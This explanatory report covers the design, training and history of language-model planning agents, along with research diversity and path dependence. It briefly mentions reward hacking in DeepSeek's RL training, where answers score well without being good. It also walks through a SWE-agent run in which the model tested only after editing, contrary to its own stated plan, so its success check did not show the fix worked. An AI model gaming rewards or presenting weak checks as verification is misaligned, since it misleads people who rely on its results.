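# Why frontier AI labs converged on language-model planning agents, and what research monoculture means for safety work

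## What language-model planning agents are

A language-model planning agent is a system in which a large language model breaks a goal into steps, acts through software tools, reads the results and revises its plan. People use these agents to fix bugs in code, research topics on the web, work with office files and handle customer service. The frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable of their time, all build such agents; they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about why the labs converged on this design. One explanation is that it suited the labs' existing expertise, customers would pay for the resulting products, and the labs' early choices shaped later ones. The rival explanation is that the design works better than any available alternative. The dispute matters for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because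 researchers who study only one kind of system may learn little about the next kind.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and other data, and then train further to be useful. People discussing "the LLM approach" often conflate three things that can change independently. The architecture is the structure of the network; the usual one today is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The training recipe is the sequence of training stages. The scaffold is the conventional program that surrounds the finished model. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) lists its parts as the control loop, tool definitions, state management and the strategy for choosing what goes into the model's input. Some engineers call this program a harness, and others use the two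 words for different parts of it. This report uses "scaffold" for the whole program.

### How developers train the model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete recipe for training six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It was first pretrained to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage took most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. Pretraining is imitation learning, which means learning to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. The demonstrators are mostly the people who wrote the text, but about 10 trillion of the tokens the K2 Team prepared were synthetic, meaning that software had generated or rewritten them.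 The model then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of selected material, with longer documents and recordings of agents at work.

All six networks are transformers with refinements. The team varied the architecture of two of the mid-sized models but kept the pretraining data and recipe the same. This comparison makes sense only because architecture and recipe are separate choices.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or issue commands that a program can execute. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which again trains the model to imitate, but on a much smaller set of demonstrations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another recent model, describes using a short round of fine-tuning to settle the format of replies and tool calls, and leaving improvements in ability to the next stage. *SERA* (2026), which describes a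 family of coding agents, notes that a model that cannot produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. The demonstrations often come from other agents. For *DCAS* (2026), researchers drew tasks from a pool of about 5,000, had an existing model write a plan for repairing each software fault and then follow it, and kept the 576 runs whose repairs passed a check.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. The reward can come from different sources. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the LLM then trains against the reward model's scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a variant for its model R1, with an earlier DeepSeek model judging the answers instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 66,000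 preference pairs for training the reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of RL, because its researchers had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which the model produces answers that score well without being good.

In mathematics and code a program can often check the answer, so developers can do without a reward model. DeepSeek's researchers tested how far this goes by itself. They took a pretrained model, skipped fine-tuning, and had the model write 16 answers to each question. An answer earned reward for being correct and for keeping to a set format. The training signal for answer *i*, its advantage, compares its reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

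A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, while limiting the size of each update and how far the model moves from an earlier copy of itself. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

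The model saw no demonstrations of reasoning during this stage. It wrote a chain of thought before its final answer, and as training went on, this text grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. DeepSeek's researchers take this as a reason to rely less on imitation, arguing that human examples limit what a model can learn from them. The argument has some force, but their starting model was already pretrained, so the result does not show that RL could produce the ability to reason from nothing. The experimental model's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released R1, the researchers added back thousands of demonstrations and a round of fine-tuning.

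RL for agents applies the same idea to longer tasks. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy acted in a practice environment, such as a sealed-off computer or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five copies into one model and fine-tuned it as the last step, whereas Beam's developers fine-tune first.

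### How the agent runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how such a model runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a text containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The scaffold executes any tool call, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

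In the notation of *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), the model at turn *t* receives

h_t = (d, y_1, o_1, …, y_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

where *d* is the task description, each *y* is an earlier output of the model (some reasoning and an action) and each *o* is what came back. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. Whatever the agent finds out during a run exists only in this history or in files it has written, and since a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex swaps the history for a shorter version when it grows too long. The plan is text as well. Codex gives the model a tool for updating a written task plan; simpler agents leave the plan in the running commentary.

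*SWE-agent* (2024) includes the full record of a run that shows this division of labour. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to fix a bug in `requests`, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had reported that under Python 3.4 the library turned the binary string `b'GET'` into the literal text `"b'GET'"`, including the prefix, which caused a 404 error. The scaffold gave the model this report and an instruction to write one piece of discussion and one command per turn.

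The model wrote that it needed to replicate the fault, then that it should find the file the user had named, and issued the command `find_file "sessions.py"`. The scaffold ran the command and returned two matches. The model wrote that the copy in the build directory was probably a by-product, and opened the other one. The scaffold displayed the first 100 of its 671 lines. These did not include the faulty call, so the model searched the file for `builtin_str`, found it on lines 16 and 428, and jumped to line 428. There it issued an edit to decode the method to ordinary text before the conversion if the method was a binary string. The scaffold applied the edit and displayed the new version of the file.

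Next the model created a short script that sent a request with a binary b'GET', and ran it. The request returned status code 200, meaning success. The model deleted the script and issued the command `submit`, and the scaffold collected the changes into a patch of three added lines. The model had used ten commands in all, and the repair passed the tests for the task. Throughout, the model only produced text, and the scaffold carried out every action on the computer.

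The run had flaws. A written plan guides the model in a run like this, but the model does not always follow it. The model had instructions to reproduce the fault before anything else and wrote that it would, but it ran its script only after the edit. The script's success therefore could not show that the edit had fixed the fault. The library's maintainers instead used an existing helper function, which the file already imported on line 21, in the part that the scaffold had displayed.

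Models have become much better since 2024, but the loop has barely changed. The agents in *You don't need long context* (2026) still issue one shell command at a time and append each result to the conversation. Rombaut examined the code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use the same plain cycle of thought, tool call and observation as their main control structure.

### Two meanings of planning

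The agent that repaired requests planned in words, but AI researchers have long used "planning" to mean a search over the predicted consequences of actions. The standard example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Before each move, it simulates continuations under the exact rules of the game and builds a tree of the resulting positions.

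No computer could search the whole game tree of chess, so AlphaZero uses a neural network to narrow the search. For any position, the network gives an expected outcome, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, and a probability for each possible move. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the move probabilities limit the breadth of the search and the expected outcome limits its depth, since the program can stop at a position and use the estimate instead of playing on to the end. The network began with random parameters and learned from games against itself. After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program.

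Games have rules that specify exactly what each move does, but most situations don't. In those situations, a searching agent needs a world model, which is an internal model that predicts how the situation will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned such a model and searched with it, and still played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

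The coding agent wrote down one edit, made it and looked at what happened. It did not list alternative edits, predict the result of each and pick the one with the highest score. Trying out an edit does little harm on a sealed-off computer, because anyone can undo a bad one. But trying out a payment or a database deletion is no substitute for predicting its result.

An LLM may contain something like a world model, even with no search on top of it. The evidence is mixed, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. Other transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal maps of the city were full of nonsensical routes.

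An agent that plans in words can also plan by search. Moatless Tools, one of the agents in Rombaut's sample, runs a language model inside a tree search from the same family as AlphaZero's. It scores the steps it tries from −100 to +100, passes the scores back up the tree, and holds trial edits in memory so that it can branch at any point. The same language-model component also works unchanged in the plain loop, so whoever sets up the agent can turn search on or off in the configuration.

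### Borderline cases

A chatbot without tools is not an agent, because it cannot act. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, Claude can only respond with text when it has no tools. Such a chatbot can reason at length and write an excellent plan for repairing the library, but a person has to carry it out. Adding a shell and a loop to the same model produces an agent. Agency in this sense belongs to the whole system, not the network, so a safety test of the bare model may miss what the agent would do.

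A system in which a language model calls a symbolic solver, a program that applies exact logical rules, may or may not be a planning agent. Suppose the model turns a hospital's staffing problem into formal constraints. If the solver finds that no roster satisfies them, and the model relaxes a constraint and tries again, the solver is one more tool and the system is a planning agent, even though some of the planning happens by search inside the solver. If a fixed program instead calls the model once to translate the problem and prints the solver's result, the system has no loop of planning, acting and observing, so it is not an agent by the definition in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The coding tool Agentless, which Rombaut also examined, is fixed in this way. It runs ten stages in a set order with no feedback between them and chooses among candidate patches by majority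 vote.

A driverless car is an agent because it acts and adjusts to what happens, but it isn't necessarily a language-model planning agent. Transformer counts Waymo's driving model, which has driven more than 200 million miles, among the non-LLM systems that learn from experience. A car that steered by a language model's written decisions would be a language-model planning agent, so the classification depends on the system's design rather than its task.

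AlphaZero is not a language-model planning agent either, although it plans more thoroughly than most coding agents. People describe both AlphaZero and DeepSeek's experiment as "pure RL", which is confusing because AlphaZero started from random parameters, while DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a huge body of text.

### The main alternatives

Several research programmes would replace some basic part of this design. RL from scratch aims to have agents learn everything by trial and error, with no human data to imitate. Ineffable Intelligence, the company founded by AlphaZero's David Silver, is pursuing this approach. World models with planning would learn to predict the consequences of actions, largely from video and other sensory data, and use those predictions to choose actions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes to do this at AMI Labs. Neurosymbolic systems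 combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules that a program can manipulate and a person can read. Predictors that do not act would estimate what is true or likely and leave every action to people. Brain-like designs take their structure or learning rules from neuroscience, partly in the hope of needing as little data and power as a brain does.

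## How far the labs have converged

The claim that the frontier labs have converged can mean that they use the same architecture, follow the same training recipe, build the same kind of system around the model, or sell to the same customers. Each claim needs to be checked separately, because a lab could replace its architecture and still sell the same coding agent. There is a strong case that the labs share a training recipe and a kind of system. Their architectures were much alike until about 2025 and have since begun to vary again. Their markets overlap but are not identical.

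### From games to language models

Between 2013 and 2019, the two best-known labs mostly built systems that could not read or write. According to Transformer, DeepMind's most prominent early research drew on neuroscience and centred on RL agents. In 2013 its researchers published a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaZero followed in 2017, and AlphaStar reached the level of top human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019.

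OpenAI, founded in late 2015, began in a similar way. In December 2016 it released Universe, software that let an agent practise on games, websites and other programs by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of agents that had learned by playing against itself, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. That October OpenAI showed a robot hand that had learned in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Language was one project among several, and GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, came out the same year.

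OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its input. By mid-2021 OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, rushed to catch up, and Google merged them in April 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched coding agents in the first half of 2025, and by 2026 developers were presenting new models mainly as a way to run agents.

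Only some of the labs now using this design switched to it from another approach. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, after GPT-3, and built language models from the start. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, both date from 2023, after ChatGPT. These labs had no game-playing programme to give up. The number of labs using the design therefore overstates how many independently compared it with an alternative and chose it.

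Parts of the older work also survived. Universe was an attempt to train agents that could use any computer program through the screen, which is close to what computer-use agents do now, but today's agents start from a model already trained on a huge body of text. RL, once DeepMind's entire method, has returned as a late stage of training.

### The architecture

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of their leading models' architectures, so most of what outsiders know comes from models with downloadable weights. These come mostly from Chinese developers, who made eight of the ten main releases between late January and mid-February 2026 that *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares.

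Until recently, frontier models had very similar architectures. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, released more than five years later, and notes how similar their structures still are. The main change the newer models share is the mixture of experts, which splits part of each layer into many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion for each token. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as having the same basic architecture, with differences in details such as how they distribute work among the experts.

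Some of this similarity comes from direct borrowing. Moonshot openly used DeepSeek's architecture as the starting point for Kimi K2, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, and Zhipu AI later used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5.

The designs have started to differ in how they handle attention. In a standard transformer, attention relates each token to every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of a million tokens has about 500 billion such pairs. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, and state-space models such as Mamba do something similar. A fixed summary can lose details, so many developers build hybrids that keep some layers of ordinary attention. The Korean model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has three linear layers for each ordinary one, which cuts memory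 and computation to about a quarter of what it would need with only ordinary layers.

Moonshot took the hybrid to a much larger scale in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The other 24 attend to the entire preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, each of those 24 layers instead selects up to 2,048 earlier positions to attend to.

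However, the Chinese developer MiniMax went back from linear to full attention for its M2 model, according to the blogger jianyuh (2025) in *LLM Architecture Evolution*. And by Raschka's account, nearly all of the new components in K3 are meant to make the model cheaper to run. Moonshot replaced about three quarters of the usual attention layers, but K3 still takes in a text and predicts what comes next.

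Two researchers have a public bet on whether such changes add up to a new architecture. Jonathan Frankle, then a Harvard professor, bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against it. In an interview with Potts (2022), Rush said the bet grew out of an interest in S4, an early state-space model, and a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years. Rush's answer was that nothing important had changed in the core. Rush already expected to lose, mainly because teams that plan very large training runs years ahead cannot take many risks.

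Forecasters have mostly agreed. A question on nearly the same proposition opened in 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and by October 2025 the combined forecast of the 19 people who had answered was 98%. The Manifold prediction market *Is attention all you need?* had a lower probability, 64%, in April 2026. One trader had sold a position against the transformer because they expected researchers to largely abandon the search for new architectures and work on RL training instead.

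With less than a month to go, Frankle looks likely to win. If hybrids count as transformer-like, he almost certainly will. If they don't, Kimi K3 still would not be enough for Rush to win, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Rush's best remaining chance is that one of the closed labs has switched to a different architecture without announcing it, which outsiders could not easily check.

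### The training recipe

Training recipes have varied less than architectures. Solar Open 2 has an unusual attention mechanism, but its developers pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens and then applied RL in practice scenarios for coding, office work and conversations with tool use. They trained twelve specialist models and taught a single model to reproduce their behaviour. The K2 Team in Abu Dhabi, whose recipe the previous section described, did much the same with five specialists.

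The leading Chinese labs follow this recipe too. DeepSeek's papers are among the clearest public descriptions of it. Moonshot refers to a supervised fine-tuning stage for K3. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reports from the technical paper that the agent stage of RL ran in 51 million sandboxes (small, sealed-off virtual computers). As codepointer reads it, efficiency gains from the new attention mechanism and faster code freed up the resources for this training. If so, the most adventurous architecture among the large open models mainly allowed its developers to do more of the standard training.

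Diffusion language models are a more serious departure. An ordinary language model writes one token after another. A diffusion model starts with a whole passage of noise or blanks and improves all the positions together over several passes. In May 2025, Google DeepMind showed Gemini Diffusion as an experiment alongside its main models. Diffusion changes the pretraining objective, but the network can still be a transformer, which is why Rush doubted in the interview that diffusion would count as a rival architecture at all. The training data are still mostly things people wrote, so a diffusion language model remains an imitation learner, much closer to GPT than to AlphaZero.

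### The agent and its customers

The strongest sign that labs now build the same form of system is that one lab's model can run in another lab's scaffold. AlphaStar's network, by contrast, could not have run in the program that controlled OpenAI's robot hand. To test K3, Moonshot ran models in three scaffolds: its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On one set of long programming tasks, it ran both K3 and Anthropic's models in Claude Code. It also reports a score for K3 in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold from academic researchers.

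Models and scaffolds are not fully interchangeable. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if a scaffold fails to return all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session. Developers also organise their agents in different ways. In one demonstration, K3 analysed 391 gravitational-wave events using more than 20 subagents in parallel, though each subagent is still a language model working with tools.

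The products are harder to compare. Moonshot sells K3 through a terminal coding agent, a desktop program for office work, a paid API and an enterprise plan. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to programmers and companies, but some developers aim at narrower markets. Solar Open 2 was built for Korean office work. Its developers report that it scored 86.8 on a Korean test of finished documents, up from 3.4 for the previous version, and claim that on this test it roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model more than six times as large. These products are not interchangeable for a buyer who needs Korean documents or wants to run the weights on its own computers. Labs that share a technical design can also run quite different businesses. Google has search, for example, while Moonshot sells subscriptions.

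### Other work inside the large labs

The large labs still fund research on systems other than language-model planning agents. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for very large generative models that simulate the world. Its Genie 3 turns a written prompt into an interactive scene that an agent can move through. Transformer reports that agents can spend only a few minutes in such a scene and do little more than walk and jump. Tim Brooks, who led the DeepMind effort, left later in 2025 to work on generative models at Meta. Microsoft is in the early stages of a similar project for video games.

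Genie is an exception to both the recipe and the form of system, since it is a world model and does not itself plan. It is a weaker exception to the labs' overall direction, because Google DeepMind has already placed SIMA 2, an agent that uses the language model Gemini, in worlds made by Genie 3. Genie may lead to other things, but here it supports the main design by giving language-model agents environments to practice in.

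OpenAI's most visible move came in June 2026, when it hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, from Google. Google had brought Shazeer back only two years earlier, in a $2.7 billion deal with Shazeer's company Character.AI (Quartz, 2026). Shazeer leads architecture research at OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. The publication Transformer takes the appointment as a hint that the transformer architecture's position is less secure than it seems. That may be right, but a head of architecture could also spend years improving attention layers, as Moonshot's engineers have. Even if a new architecture replaced the transformer entirely, labs could use the same pretraining and RL to turn it into the same coding agent.

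Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has estimated a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. He evidently has serious doubts about the design, even though his lab relies on it. Some doubters have left to found start-ups, including David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026.

### Has AI research narrowed?

The labs employ a small share of the world's AI researchers, so the field can stay varied even if its richest members all do the same thing. Several groups have tried to measure how varied the field is from published papers.

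The best-known attempt predates ChatGPT. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, took the 1.84 million papers on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. An algorithm sorted the words in their abstracts into 750 topics, of which the researchers kept 557 after removing generic or unreadable ones. They then computed several measures of diversity. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, adds up over all pairs of different topics

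D = Σ p_i p_j d_ij

where *p* is a topic's share of the research and *d* is the distance between two topics, which is large when they rarely occur in the same paper. Take two topics at a distance of 0.8. If each has half of the research, D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If one has 90%, D falls to about 0.14.

By this index, and by simpler measures of balance, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Some checks with other methods showed a slight decline. A measure that ignores topic size behaved differently and in one version kept rising until 2020, so minority topics had not disappeared. "Stagnation" therefore describes the result more fairly than the "narrowing" in the paper's title, which is phrased as a question.

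Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without company authors, using samples of 1,000 each from the years after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. A second analysis, of 188 organisations, also found companies less diverse on most measures, but many of its estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence. The least diverse organisations included universities (Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as companies (Google and Microsoft).

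In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much pairs of papers from the same year differ in their terminology, on a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. In mathematics and physics, the average hardly changed between 2015 and 2025. In computer science, it fell in almost a straight line, which they attribute to the field concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. The fall began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

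This seems to contradict Klinger and colleagues, who found AI research still broadening in 2015 and 2016, but both findings can be true. AI was taking over a growing part of computer science, so computer science papers could become more alike while AI itself took in new topics. Some of the decline in the new study may also come from formatting. A similar fall in the biomedical papers came largely from standard publishing text. Computer science papers were becoming more uniform in format over the same decade, and Bekkerman and colleagues did not apply the same filter to them. They did inspect the most common terms, which supports their explanation.

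Measuring language models' share of research requires counting papers by topic. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The table gives their counts for later years and each topic's share of the 19,800 papers in 2025, calculated from those counts. A paper can fall under more than one topic.

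| Topic | Earlier papers | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 944 (2023) | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models | 757 (2023) | 2,101 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 1,202 | 6.1% |
| State-space models | 3 (2023) | 42 | 0.2% |
| World models | 4 (2023) | 40 | 0.2% |

The share of papers on language models grew from less than 4% to nearly a fifth in three years, though that is still far from all of them. The true figure is probably higher, because a paper can rely on a language model without naming it in the title or keywords. The last two rows come from single labels and will miss related work under other names. Papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. RL's share stayed steady, at 5.6% in 2017 and 6.1% in 2025, though much of the recent work may be about training language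 models.

Research on language models has mostly added to other AI research, but in some places it has displaced it. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, papers labelled "large language models" went from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, while machine translation never regained its 2019 peak of 64. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), which compares 2019–2021 with 2022–2024, finds that the five topics in steepest decline all belong to general machine learning, including offline RL and learning on graphs. Khanbayov and Kurban, using different papers and labels, find that offline RL grew until at least 2023, so the trend for any single topic depends a good deal on which papers are counted and how they are labelled. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers,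 describes graph methods as levelling off, with agents and safety among the areas that grew.

Counts of papers are also a poor measure of spending or computing power. A training run that costs a lab hundreds of millions of dollars may produce one technical report, or none, while a student's experiment with a state-space model counts as a full paper. Research effort inside the labs could therefore be far more concentrated than these figures indicate.

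Judging by publication data, world models are the alternative most likely to alter this convergence soon. They now meet the criteria Khanbayov and Kurban developed to identify topics about to grow sharply, which include rapid recent growth and a spread across several conferences. When they tested the criteria on topics from 2022, 19 of the 71 flagged topics had at least tripled by 2025. That is twice the rate for topics in general, but most of the flagged topics did not grow that much.

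## Path dependence: expertise, hardware and imitation

A few early choices may have made language-model agents more attractive to every lab that chose later. Economists call this path dependence, and they have argued since the 1980s about how often it leads to bad results.

### Keyboards and track gauges

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a process path-dependent when events long past, including accidents, can strongly influence its outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error so that the typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and gave the keyboard nearly its present QWERTY layout. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon found ways to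 avoid jamming altogether, and some used a more sensible layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and instructors taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David attributes this outcome to three conditions: a keyboard was useful only with a typist who knew it, each layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily relearn. The result was lock-in, a state in which no one gains by switching alone, even to an option that would be better if everyone switched.

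Path dependence differs from inertia, the tendency to carry on because change takes time and effort. A railway that runs an old locomotive until it wears out shows inertia, which ends when the locomotive is replaced. The standard track gauge, which Puffert traces in *Path Dependence* to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, shows path dependence. It has outlasted all of the early railways' equipment because each new set of wheels had to fit the existing track, and each new stretch of track had to fit the existing wheels. Similarly, a lab that keeps using the chips it has already bought shows only inertia, unless something also pushes it to buy the same kind again.

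The test for path dependence is whether a different order of early events could have produced a different winner. Path dependence also differs from the sunk-cost error, in which someone continues a project because of money already spent when stopping would pay better, because it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. The typists and offices in David's account all chose sensibly, given what the others had chosen. Popularity alone doesn't show path dependence, since most people may use something because they would have preferred it whatever had happened early on.

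### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur, the other economist who developed the idea, gave it a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He showed that when technologies improve with use, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best. An observer cannot predict the winner from supply and demand, and ordinary taxes or subsidies do little to change the result afterwards.

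In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or B and keeps it. The adopters are of two types, with opposite tastes. Each adopter knows what both technologies are worth to them at that moment and picks the one worth more. Only the order of arrival is unknown.

Suppose the adopters are AI labs. R-labs employ mostly language researchers and value A at 10 and B at 8. S-labs employ mostly robotics researchers and value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to the value of A or 0.8 to the value of B, so a lab compares

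value of A = taste for A + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of A)

value of B = taste for B + 0.8 × (earlier adopters of B)

This example combines two versions of Arthur's model. In the basic version, from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), tastes differ but both technologies improve at the same rate. In a later version, everyone has the same tastes and one technology improves faster. The table gives the values when every lab so far has chosen A.

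| Labs that have chosen A | A for an R-lab | B for an R-lab | A for an S-lab | B for an S-lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 18 | 10 |

If the first five labs happen to be R-labs, all five choose A, and every later lab then prefers A, whichever type it is. If the first 20 labs had chosen B instead, B would now be worth 24 to an R-lab and 26 to an S-lab, compared with the 20 and 18 they get from A. No lab can reach those values alone, because the first lab to choose B gets only 8 or 10, depending on its type.

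B has an advantage because three S-labs in a row at the start are enough to lock it in, while A needs five R-labs. If each new lab is equally likely to be either type, and labs follow their own taste when the values are equal, B takes over about 84% of the time and A about 16%. The technology with more potential usually wins, but not always. Path dependence and merit can both affect the same outcome, so showing that early events mattered does not show that the wrong technology won.

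The lock-in also depends on A continuing to improve. If A stopped gaining value after its fourth adopter, S-labs would keep choosing B. After six had chosen it, B would be worth 12.8 to an R-lab, compared with 12 for A, so R-labs would switch to B too. Arthur points out more generally that two technologies can share a market when the gains from experience run out. When adoption makes a technology less attractive, for instance by raising the price of something it needs, new adopters tend to choose whichever technology has fewer users.

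Arthur also warns against explaining a technology's success by its present superiority. Petrol cars gained a small lead over steam cars in the late 1890s, and manufacturers then spent decades improving petrol cars. Steam cars might have done as well with the same attention. Labs have likewise spent far more on improving language models than on rival approaches, which may partly explain why language models perform better today. But we cannot infer from this how good the rivals would have become.

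### Skills and tools

Several mechanisms in AI could produce the gain per adopter. The most obvious is experience. A team that has trained several large language models knows which settings make a training run fail, and it has working code for the next one. *The Benchmark Lottery* describes how such advantages grow as a class of models that wins recognition attracts more research and tuning, which further improves its results. Labs that publish their methods pass some of the gain on to competitors. Moonshot, for example, used DeepSeek's architecture as the starting point for Kimi K2.

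But much of this experience would still be useful for another design. A large world model, like a language model, needs thousands of chips running together without failures. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up. Now that they have, a lab willing to bet on a new approach could quickly give it enormous computing power.

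DeepMind and OpenAI both moved to language models from games and robotics, which is also evidence against the view that experts simply stick to what they know. But they had much less money and infrastructure tied to games and robotics than they now have tied to language models.

### Chips and software

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker uses examples from early computer science to show how a hardware lottery can delay progress by making a good idea look like a failure.

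The transformer suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a text in parallel, whereas earlier recurrent networks had to process them in order. Once transformers became important, chip designers and programmers had reason to optimise hardware and code for them. Their work made later transformers cheaper to train, which gave labs another reason to choose them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips could strengthen this cycle at the expense of designs such as text diffusion models, which might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware.

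Research can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, to help create a market for them. And current hardware leaves room for large changes in model architecture, such as Moonshot's new attention layers in Kimi K3.

The hardware lottery helps to explain why labs converged on big, dense neural networks, but not why those networks mostly predict text. Current hardware may be a serious obstacle to brain-like designs that need sparse or irregular computation. But world models and game-playing agents are usually neural networks too, and, like language models, they spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications.

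### Data and benchmarks

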